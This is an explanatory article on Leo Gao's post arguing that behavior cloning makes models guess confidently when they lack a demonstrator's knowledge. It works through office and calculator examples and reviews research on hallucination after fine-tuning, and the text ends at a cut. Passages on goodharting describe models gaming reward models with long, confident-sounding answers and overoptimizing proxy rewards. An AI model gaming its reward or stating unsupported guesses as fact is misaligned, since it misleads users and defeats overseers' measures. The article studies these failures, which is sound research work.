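# Leo Gao's "Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated": why copying people can make a model guess with confidence

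## What the post is about, and the ideas it relies on

Behavior cloning trains a machine-learning model to imitate people. Developers record human demonstrators, then adjust the model until it gives the highest possible probability to the recorded actions. In a short December 2021 post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that such a model acts as if it had the demonstrator's knowledge, so when it lacks information the demonstrator had, it guesses with confidence. Gao thought that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its actions, helps counter this problem but carries the risk that the model learns to score well without doing the task well.

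The post appeared on 5 December 2021, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2021), a site that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong. Much early writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, came out on that forum. Gao was then a member of EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group. EleutherAI traces its beginnings to July 2020, when Gao, Connor Leahy and Sid Black set up a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, in the open. The group released a large training corpus called the Pile at the end of 2020 and the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. A retrospective on the EleutherAI blog lists Gao's move to OpenAI among the events of April to July 2022, so Gao wrote the post some months before joining the company whose models are its main example.

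### Behavior cloning

Behavior cloning is a form of imitation learning, in which a model learns from demonstrations and never receives a score for its own performance. Imitation learning is useful because, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, it is often simple to demonstrate a task such as grasping an object with a robot arm, but hard to design a reward function that would produce the same behavior. Some forms of imitation learning are more elaborate, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer the demonstrator's goal. Behavior cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction.

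Each record in the data is a pair: a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. The model, which this literature calls a policy and writes as π, assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action it could take in that situation. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over all the demonstrated pairs. *LM-GRASP* (2026) gives the same objective (as a loss to minimize, so with a minus sign) and applies it to scheduling. There the situation is the list of jobs already placed in order, the action is the choice of the next job, and the demonstrator is a search program instead of a person.

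Because the score is logarithmic, a clone scores best when it reproduces the frequencies of what people did, which matters for the rest of Gao's argument. Suppose that in the same recorded situation, demonstrators turned left 70% of the time and right 30%. If the clone gives "left" the probability *p*, its average score is 0.7 log *p* + 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.7. The formula doesn't include whether turning left was a good idea or what information the clone has about the road.

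Gao describes behavior cloning as "a fairly strong baseline" despite its simplicity, and later theory supports this. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed to come close to the expert's performance need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the set of candidate policies is not too rich. Their result addresses the best-known complaint about behavior cloning, that small early errors lead the model into situations where it imitates less well and makes more errors. Gao's complaint is instead about demonstrators who act on something the learner cannot see. Foster and colleagues assume that the expert chooses actions based on the same state the learner observes, so their guarantee does not obviously apply to Gao's case.

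For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Seen this way, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts and answers, is behavior cloning whenever people wrote the answers. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) explicitly equates the two. Two days before Gao posted, a forum member had linked on LessWrong to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. It describes its imitation learning as just the usual language-modeling loss on examples of good behavior, except that the loss was computed only over the response and not the prompt, which improved results significantly.

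Gao counts prompting GPT-3 as behavior cloning too. GPT-3 was not trained on a curated set of demonstrations, but its training text contained many passages that amount to demonstrations, such as answered questions, worked problems, and transcripts of people helping one another. When a prompt sets up a task, the model continues the text as such a passage would. The objective is still log-probability, and the only difference is that the model clones every task demonstration in the corpus at once instead of demonstrations of a single task.

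Describing pretraining as behavior cloning seems right as a statement about the training objective. The description fits the demonstrator less well, because the "expert" is now an enormous crowd of writers who know different things, and many of them aren't experts. But Gao's argument doesn't require skilled writers, only writers who knew things that don't appear in the text the model sees, which is true of nearly anyone who writes. If pretraining does count as behavior cloning, the argument covers a freshly pretrained model as well as one that developers have fine-tuned on human answers.

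### Two senses of calibration

The word "miscalibrated" in the title can mislead, because machine-learning researchers mostly use it to describe predictions. A model's predictions are calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted things occur. Suppose a model trained on conversations at a railway information desk gives a 60% probability, on a hundred occasions, that the clerk's next word will be "four", as in "platform four". Those predictions are calibrated if the clerk said "four" on about sixty of those occasions.

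A model's behavior is calibrated when it asserts, hedges, asks or abstains as its own chance of being right warrants. Suppose the model works at a train station's information desk, and a traveler asks for a platform when the model has a 60% chance of naming the right one. A right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 because the traveler misses the train, and sending the traveler to the departure board scores 0. Answering without hedging then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should point to the board. With a 90% chance of being right, the same answer scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, so the model should give it. The break-even point is 75%, but it would change with the stakes, so there is no single correct rate of hedging.

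Gao's post is about whether a model behaves with too much or too little confidence "for its own knowledge and abilities". Its examples involve how often a model asks questions or uses a calculator. A model can assign accurate probabilities to text and still behave with the wrong level of confidence. Suppose a model imitates a station clerk who knows the timetable. The clerk hardly ever tells people to check the board, so a model that accurately predicts the clerk's words gives that reply almost no probability, even when the model is unsure of the platform. Showing that a language model's probabilities are accurate therefore doesn't by itself answer Gao's concern.

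Gao writes that a cloned model will "randomly hallucinate facts", where hallucination means stating something false or unsupported as if it were known. Hallucination is distinct from miscalibrated prediction, and researchers can measure the two separately. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tracked both at every fifth step while fine-tuning T5-Small, a small language model. In some runs, the experimenters deliberately worsened the model's calibration by repeating 5% of the training data ten times, to see how this affected the rate of hallucination. Gao's concern is closer to the one in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which warns that fine-tuning may teach a model to answer confidently beyond what it knows.

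### Reinforcement learning and its hazards

Unlike cloning, reinforcement learning takes outcomes into account. The model acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to do what earned a high reward. At the railway desk with the scoring above, a model that always gave a flat answer would lose points whenever its chance of being right fell below 75%, so training would push it toward the board in those cases. This is roughly why Gao expects reinforcement learning to favor calibrated behavior.

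But no such score exists for most of what people want from a language model, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of two outputs they prefer. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would choose. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

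The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a model optimized hard enough against it can raise the score in ways that no longer serve its purpose. Gao calls this goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Less than a year after the post, he and two colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to avoid the cost of collecting new human labels. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising. The experiment is synthetic, since a model replaced people throughout,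 but it shows the pattern in a setting where the experimenters could measure the "true" reward exactly.

One form of Goodharting is gaming a reward model with long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, an example given in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. If human judges prefer answers that sound confident, RLHF could end up rewarding the behavior that Gao hoped reinforcement learning would remove.

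A common brake on goodharting is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training, it is

Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

summed over the possible outputs *y*. Developers multiply this number by a coefficient and subtract it from the reward. To take a small case, suppose the starting model hedges on a certain question 10% of the time and answers flatly the other 90%, and training moves it to 50% each. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. A move from 10% to 50% in how often the model opens with a compliment to the user would cost exactly as much. The formula contains probabilities and nothing about what a change is good for, and this indifference is Gao's objection to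 relying on the standard penalty.

In later experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did little more than stopping training earlier would have. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They cautioned that this result might depend on the settings of the training run.

### The form of the post and its reception

The whole post takes about three minutes to read. It reports no experiment and contains no data. Gao defines behavior cloning, works through the case of a demonstrator with more common-sense knowledge than the model, considers the reverse case, and extends the point to differences in reasoning ability. For evidence that the problem is real there is little more than the remark that it "definitely happens in GPT-2/3 currently", with links to papers on hallucination. A footnote supplies the one piece of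 mathematics, the identity

P(x) = Σ P(x|h) P(h),

where *x* is what the demonstrator does, *h* is something hidden from the model, and the sum runs over the possible values of *h*. The post ends with a proposal for a different kind of distance penalty, one that would make it cheap for training to correct calibration and expensive to change anything else.

The identity is elementary probability and indisputable. The post also asserts that it explains the hallucinations of actual language models, but this is an empirical claim that the post does not test. Gao predicts that the fault will persist in superhuman models trained the same way, because the objective gives no incentive for calibration at any scale.

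The post has three comments, none of which disputes its argument. One is a moderator's note adding the post to the Alignment Forum, a companion site of LessWrong. Another points to a post called "Against Mimicry". The third mentions "Shaking the foundations", a 2021 paper by Ortega and colleagues about a related problem. When a model continues its own text, it treats its earlier words as though the well-informed expert had written them, and so treats its own mistakes as evidence.

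Other writers on the forum took up the idea. "Alignment research exercises", from February 2022, asks readers how a model might come to behave in a misaligned way if it clones a human who starts with more or less knowledge than it has. The question presents Gao's argument as an exercise, and the link to answers presumably leads to his post. "Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis", from June 2022, cites Gao, along with Ortega and colleagues, as having noticed what goes wrong when developers train a model on fixed data and then let it act. In its example, a model has data on a person's shorts and ice cream but not on the weather, and infers that wearing shorts causes the person to eat ice cream.

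## Why copying a better-informed person leads a model to guess

In Gao's argument, the demonstrator knows some fact *h* that the model cannot see, and so rarely asks about it. Training rewards the model for matching what the demonstrator did, so the model learns to ask just as rarely. But what the demonstrator did instead of asking depended on *h*. Since the model cannot see *h*, the best it can do in choosing those actions is to average over the values *h* might have.

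### The two offices

Suppose clients phone a company to find out which of its two offices handles their case. Office A handles 70% of the clients and office B handles 30%. The employee who answers knows every client's office and names it directly in 95% of calls. In the other 5%, the employee first asks the client to read the office's name from a letter, at the same rate for both offices. The model learns from transcripts of the calls, which don't include what the employee already knew.

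A perfect clone says "A" in 66.5% of calls (0.95 × 0.7), says "B" in 28.5% and asks in 5%, just as often as the person does. But the person said "A" only to clients of office A, while the clone says it whichever office the client needs. Its direct answers are therefore right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1, and asking first 0.9, since asking gets the client to the right office but takes a little time.

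| | Says "A" | Says "B" | Asks | Direct answers right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 66.5% | 28.5% | 5% | 100% | 0.995 |
| Perfect clone | 66.5% | 28.5% | 5% | 58% | about 0.20 |
| Always says "A" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Always asks | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0.90 |

The clone does worse than a model that gives every client the same answer, and much worse than one that always asks.

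*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* gives the general case in a footnote as P(x) = Σ P(x|h) P(h), where *x* is the reply and *h*, in this example, is the client's office. The person says "B" with probability 0 to a client of office A and 0.95 to a client of office B, so the clone says "B" with probability 0 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. Someone could produce the same distribution of replies by drawing an office at random, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and then answering as the person would after looking the client up. This is what Gao means by taking a guess and then acting as though one had observed it. The clone's replies are distributed as if it followed these two steps, though a neural network need not actually carry them out. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable reply, but the clone then says "A" to everybody and still doesn't ask.

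More than a year before Gao's post, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had proved the same averaging result for agents that learn from a teacher who sees more than they do. In one of their examples, an agent faces several doors, say four. The first is worth 1 point but opens only with a code that the agent would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the 2-point door, so a clone picks among the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. The first door is the best choice for an agent that cannot tell the others apart, but the clone never tries it because the teacher never does. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same problem for a robot that has to rely on sight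 because it lacks a sense of touch, and whose demonstrations never include the exploring it would need to do.

The door clone is harder to correct than the office clone. Weihs and colleagues point out that if developers later train it on rewards, it has to find the code by chance. The office clone already asks in 5% of calls, so later training can reinforce the asking.

### Calibrated about what the person would say

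Behavior cloning uses log loss, which rewards the model for assigning accurate probabilities to what the person would say. The clone is therefore calibrated about the person's words, but not about whether its own answer is true. The person's "A" is always right, while the clone's "A" is right 70% of the time and its "B" only 30% of the time. The clone gives both answers in the same words and the same assured tone, because the person it copies had no reason to sound unsure.

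Log loss also penalizes the model for asking more often, even when that serves the clients better. The loss here is the average of −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual reply. The perfect clone's loss is about 0.78. A model that asked in half of all calls and otherwise split its answers 70 to 30 would serve the clients much better, with an average score of 0.53, but its loss would be about 1.27. Further training would bring its rate of asking back down to 5%.

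The objection is partly right. The clone's 70-to-30 split between the offices accurately estimates where an unknown client belongs, so its probabilities contain the information a model would need to decide to ask, but cloning doesn't use them for that. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a split reflects uncertainty. Cloning a person who greets callers with "hello" 70% of the time and "good morning" 30% of the time produces the same split, even though there is nothing to ask about.

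Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, quantify the part of the loss that comes from missing knowledge. They study self-distillation, in which a language model learns from a second copy of itself that has extra material in its prompt, such as the solution to a math problem. This is a clean test of Gao's premise because the teacher is "no stronger than the student, only better informed", as Robert and Qader (2026) write in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. Hossain and colleagues prove that the student can at best match the teacher's behavior averaged over the hidden material, and that some loss remains however long training goes on. This loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden material, meaning how much the action reveals about what the teacher saw. In the office example, it accounts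 for about 0.58 of the clone's loss of 0.78. The other 0.20 arises because the person sometimes asks, unpredictably. The two parts are easy to separate in a made-up example, but Hossain and colleagues note that developers can't compute the part due to missing knowledge during training.

This fits Gao's remark that the failure is silent. A developer watching the loss sees it level off, as it would for any task with some variety in it, and a client who hears "B" can't tell whether it is a guess or a fact.

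### Differences in knowledge and in skill

The model can also know more than the person it copies. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that a human expert often has richer senses than a robot, but that a robot may record some things more accurately and more often than a person can. Suppose the office model has the client database and the person on the phone does not. The person has to ask every caller for information, so the clone does too, even when it could look up the answer. If the person sometimes guesses, the clone reproduces the guesses, including the wrong ones. Gao regards this as the less dangerous error, though it wastes effort and may lead people to underestimate what the model can do. A model can make both errors, on different subjects.

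Gao's calculator case shows that the problem can arise even when the person and the model have the same information. Both see the same multiplication problem, and each can solve it unaided or use a calculator for a small deduction. Under the scoring from the office example, using the calculator earns 0.9. A person who gets 98% of such problems right unaided averages 0.96, so it makes sense for them not to use it. A model that gets only 60% right averages 0.2 unaided and should always use the calculator, but a clone of this person never does. If we swap the two success rates, the person always uses the calculator and so does the clone, which earns 0.9 instead of the 0.96 it could average unaided. With these numbers, the overconfident clone loses 0.7 per problem and the underconfident one loses 0.06. This agrees with Gao's view that overconfidence is the worse error, though different scoring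 could change that.

Here the hidden fact *h* is the answer to the multiplication, which the problem determines but the model can't reliably work out. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured something close to this on math problems. A model with the full solution in its prompt used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per answer, against about 183 times without it. Part of the drop came from the answers being about a seventh as long, but the rate per word still fell by roughly two-thirds. A student model that copies these answers also copies their confidence, which was justified only because the first model had the solution.

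### More context and larger models

According to Gao, giving the model everything the person knows would solve the problem in theory. If each transcript came with the client's file, the clone would name the right office whenever it answered directly, and would score 0.995, the same as the person.

Experiments in simple environments support this. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark paper on self-driving cars, includes a test in which the expert always sees the goal and the imitator sees it only from nearby. The imitator never learned to explore. When both saw everything, or both saw only their surroundings, cloning quickly reached the best possible score. The result when both saw only their surroundings suggests that developers could instead choose a demonstrator who knows as little as the model. In the office, that would be a new employee who has to ask. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) uses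 a compromise for language-model agents. Its teacher uses the extra information but is less capable because it has to stay within a set distance of what a teacher without that information would do.

Gao doubts that supplying the missing context would work in practice, because people rely on a great deal that they never write down. If the developers forget even one item, the model guesses it, and nothing alerts them. Extra context also doesn't help in the calculator case, where the model already had all the information.

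However, a model can sometimes imitate a better-informed person without this problem. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a diagram of which variables influence which, and gives a necessary and sufficient condition on it for imitation to be feasible when the learner lacks some of the expert's inputs. The problem arises only when the hidden fact affects the person's action and nothing the model can see can substitute for it.

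Gao's prediction that even superhuman models will have this fault clearly holds in the office example, because no amount of training data shows where a particular caller belongs. A larger model would only estimate the 70-to-30 split more exactly. The prediction is less clear for facts that a better model could work out. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts at math problems partway and let the model continue. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37% without it. A model with 4 billion parameters did so 67% and 50% of the time, so the advantage of having the solution fell from 40 percentage points to 17.

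Gao's leading example, common sense, seems to belong with the math problems, since a larger model can acquire it from more text. This leaves the weaker claim that a model can surpass its demonstrators and still be miscalibrated in its behavior, because it copies how often they asked questions, which is more often than it now needs to.

### A robot that copies only the failures

*Against mimicry*, one of the two works named in the comments, is an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system is attractive for safety because it should never do anything the user wouldn't do.

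In Christiano's counterexample, a robot learns to stack blocks by copying a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot then copies the person best by failing every time. Log loss gives the same result, because the robot can't match the quick successes whatever it does. It can improve its score only on the failures, and it scores best on those by always failing. The user wants slow, successful stacking, which the person never demonstrates.

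In both arguments, the best action for the learner is one that the demonstrator had little or no reason to take. Christiano's robot can't carry out the person's action, whereas Gao's clone can but doesn't know when it is appropriate. Christiano did consider that the person may have information the system lacks, but he lists this among the initial objections that turn out not to be too serious, because the system can predict the person's behavior from whatever it does observe. For Gao, that prediction is the problem, because it leads the clone to name an office without knowing the client in almost every call, which the person on the phone would never do. Copying therefore doesn't even provide the safety property that made it attractive.

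Christiano's fallback is to have the robot maximize something instead of imitating, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behavior. This is close to Gao's turn to reinforcement learning, and Christiano has similar misgivings about it. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway* he looks for a way to combine the strengths of imitation and maximization, since practical systems are likely to be very capable in some respects and worse than people in others.

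### Guesses that become evidence

The other work named in the comments, *Shaking the foundations*, is a technical report from the AI company DeepMind that came out about six weeks before Gao's post. In it, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) ask what happens after a clone has made its guess. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that sees only the expert's choices and their results learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

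The error lies in how the model updates. Someone who watches the expert take action *a*, followed by outcome *o*, should revise their beliefs about the hidden fact like this:

P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) P(a|h) P(o|h, a).

The middle factor, P(a|h), is there because the expert's choice reveals what the expert knew. A choice the model made itself reveals nothing of the kind, so Ortega and colleagues treat it as an intervention, written do(a), and the factor drops out:

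P(h | do(a), o) ∝ P(h) P(o|h, a).

Suppose the office clone has just told a client "B". If it treats its reply as evidence, the probability that the client belongs to B rises to 100%, because the person it copies was never wrong. If it treats the reply as an intervention, the probability stays at 30%.

This corrects what the model concludes from its guess, but the model still guesses. Its first reply comes from the same distribution as before, so the corrected clone still asks in only 5% of calls and still scores about 0.20. If the client then asks for the office's opening hours, the corrected clone draws again and may well give those of office A. Ortega and colleagues also state the identity from Gao's footnote, and they identify the procedure as Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The method is to draw a hypothesis at random from one's current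 beliefs, act as if it were true, observe the result, and update. It works well when one gets many tries and sees the result of each.

They illustrate this with five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. The demonstrator, an expert, usually picks the best machine. They ran each version of the imitator three times, for twenty rounds each. The version that took its own choices as evidence settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. The version that treated them as interventions was playing mainly the best machine by the end of all three. In Gao's cases, the model usually gets only one try, and the client is the one harmed by a wrong answer.

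The correction also doesn't always help. In a task from *PAST* (2026), a string passes if all its bits match. A teacher who knows one hidden bit repeats it and always passes. A student that imitates this teacher from its own half-finished strings learns nothing, because the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the student has written so far. With ten bits, it passes once in 512 tries. An ordinary clone of the teacher's finished strings would choose the first bit at random, treat it as evidence for the rest, and pass every time. Sticking to a guess does no harm in this task because any consistent guess passes, but a consistent guess about which office handles a client's case can still be wrong.

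Recorded demonstrations can't supply the correction in general, either. Ortega and colleagues would train the model by letting it act and then having an expert who knows *h* show what they would have done at that point. A fixed dataset contains only what followed the expert's own actions. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would not be enough, because a recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case with a different *h*. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the context reveals a lot about the hidden fact, as a long, detailed prompt might.

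*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies this to made-up facts in text. A language model that lacks information about who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own sentence as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats the claim. Gao's argument explains the first mention of Maxwell, and the argument of Ortega and colleagues explains the later ones.

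In their main experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which experts open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed at random, and only the experts knew them. The trained model set switches as an expert would and then predicted that the lock would be open. The experimenters next trained it further on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the real one fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of padlocks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The further training removed most of the model's false confidence without making its guesses much better, as one would expect if false confidence and missing knowledge are separate problems.

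Douglas and colleagues also describe an opposite error, in which a model acts as if its own later moves will be poor. In a three-round card game, a player who picks diamonds every round always wins. A player who starts with hearts wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with hearts, because few who started with diamonds kept picking them. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time, even though it would have kept picking diamonds if it had started with them. This resembles Gao's reverse case, in which a model is more capable than its demonstrators but plays no better than they did.

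They argue that a larger model wouldn't fix either error, since even a perfect predictor of the same data would make both. Training the model on its own games does help. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of this training raised the average score of a model prompted to win from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. They also prove that a model that keeps retraining on its own successful attempts approaches the best possible policy, if the task is finite and the model initially gives every action some probability. This method needs an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a padlock opened. The transcript of a phone call doesn't record whether the client went to the right office.

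## Whether training on demonstrations makes language models hallucinate

In April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of Gao's co-authors on the overoptimization experiments, made a closely related argument about SFT in a talk. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman said that a language model contains a kind of graph of facts from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning teaches it to turn those facts into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has that fact, the example teaches it to give correct answers. But if the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model doesn't have the answer, "Solo", that example teaches it to answer even when it lacks the fact.

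Like Gao, Schulman called this training behavior cloning and blamed hallucination on the gap between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows. In the office example, the missing fact was about one particular caller. In Schulman's example, it is a fact about the world that the writer of the answer knows and the model doesn't. Writers can't easily avoid such cases, because they usually don't know what the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when a stronger model writes the answers. He thought a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions, but also to hallucinate more.

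### Lying, carelessness and ignorance

The language-processing researcher Yoav Goldberg put Schulman's argument more strongly in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), writing that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". When a demonstrated answer is outside the model's knowledge, the model may memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but of little use for new questions. Or it may generalize from the example and learn to make things up. Goldberg limits the claim to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. He considers supervised training very effective for tasks such as summarizing a supplied text.

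A reader commented that the demonstrated answers are true, so it was unclear why the model would learn to lie. The model gives false answers later, to other questions. The word "lie" is also a problem, because lying means saying something one believes to be false, and a model can invent a film title without knowing the right one.

A more fitting term is "negligent falsehood", which Jacob Hilton, Gao's coauthor on the overoptimization experiments, uses in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post that thanks Gao for feedback. It means a statement that is "unacceptably likely to be false" when the system could feasibly have recognized this. Suppose a model gives the wrong title for the Han Solo film. If it picked up that title from its training text and had no sign of the mistake, the error is ignorance. If its probabilities were spread over ten titles and it stated one without hedging,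 the error is negligence. If it had the right title and gave another to mislead the user, the error is deceit.

Gao's argument predicts negligence. The office clone's unqualified answer of "B" is an example, since the clone gives B only a 30% chance of being right. Whether a language model is negligent depends on whether it can tell what it doesn't know. Schulman thought that models can, at least for simple questions. Hilton concedes that negligent falsehoods are harder to identify than falsehoods in general, and most experiments only count wrong answers.

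### An early objection from InstructGPT

Another reader of Goldberg's essay objected that the evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI had made its InstructGPT models by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human-written answers (SFT) and then applying RLHF. The reader cited a chart in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) that shows the SFT models hallucinating less than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models. Someone replied that the chart was misleading because it pooled models of different sizes. According to the reply, the SFT model hallucinated less than the RLHF model only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin.

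The paper confirms that the chart pools three model sizes because data was limited, and it breaks the results down by size in an appendix. Even if the reply is right about that breakdown, the objection still holds for the largest model. The bigger problem is that the chart covers only closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the prompt. GPT-3 made things up in 41% of these tasks and the RLHF models in 21%. In such tasks the demonstrator and the model read the same text, so the demonstrator knows little that the model would have to guess, and by Gao's argument cloning should do little harm.

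Ouyang and colleagues also report results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that models answer from memory. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers 28% of the time, the SFT model 52%, and the two versions of the RLHF model 71% and 76%. The RLHF models did better than the SFT model, as Schulman and Goldberg would expect, but the SFT model also did much better than the model it started from. Nearly half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative, so it often avoided committing to an answer. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, which is different from guessing at facts they never learned.

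### Training on answers the model did not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, citing both Gao's post and Schulman's talk for it. They first checked which trivia questions their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They asked it each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

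The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the experimenters stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they did much more harm. Between those two points, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the full test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on facts that the original model had always got right. The accuracy of a model trained only on such well-known facts fell only from 40.5% to 40.0% on the full test.

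A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *U* is the same for unknown facts. It predicts 44.2% for a model that has fitted a set of only known facts, and 28.6% for one that has fitted a set of only unknown facts. The effect also reached unrelated questions. Learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at saying who founded a company, though the coefficient for unknown facts shrank from −8.3 to −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

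This partly answers the argument, in another comment on Goldberg's essay, that a model will simply learn a new fact if developers retrain the whole network. The model did learn the new facts eventually, but it then got more of the old ones wrong. The extra errors were almost all on questions the model could have answered before fine-tuning, whereas Gao's argument is about questions it could never answer.

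Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model says to those. They reasoned that a model can't fit each unfamiliar training example separately, at least at first, but can reduce its total loss on them with one "blind guess", the same for every unfamiliar question:

P_guess = the P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where L is the loss, sᵢ is the response attached to example *i*, and the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess gives each response the frequency it has among those examples. This is Gao's averaging over hidden facts, applied to what the model doesn't know about the world.

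To test the idea, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the correct answers to familiar questions were split evenly among all four letters. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's answers came to half B and half C. When the unfamiliar examples also used all four letters equally, the model's answers moved toward an even split among the four.

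They then replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions in a trivia set with "I don't know". The resulting model mostly answered familiar questions correctly and output "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. For a control version, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, and that model gave the response about as often to familiar questions as to unfamiliar ones. The examples of doubt therefore have to cover things that are unfamiliar to the particular model being trained.

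Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabeling on a training set in which half the facts were unknown. Trained on the original answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong. Trained with "I don't know" in place of the unknown answers, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or 36% right and 22% wrong as a share of all questions. Relabeling reduced wrong answers by about 60%, but it also reduced right answers.

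Kang's experiments are good evidence for Gao's mechanism in language models, because changing the training answers to unfamiliar questions changed the model's guesses as the averaging argument predicts. The experiments also show that behavior cloning can teach calibrated behavior if the demonstrations are first adjusted to the model. Kang and colleagues say their account covers only completely unfamiliar questions, but models partly know the answers to many real questions. They saw the same default under reinforcement learning, where whether the model guessed or said "I don't know" depended on the reward for abstaining.

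### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Another possible explanation for the errors that Gekhman and colleagues measured is that learning a new fact may damage an old one stored in a similar way. Sun and colleagues found some evidence for this, summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). After a model learned new facts, the words used in their answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

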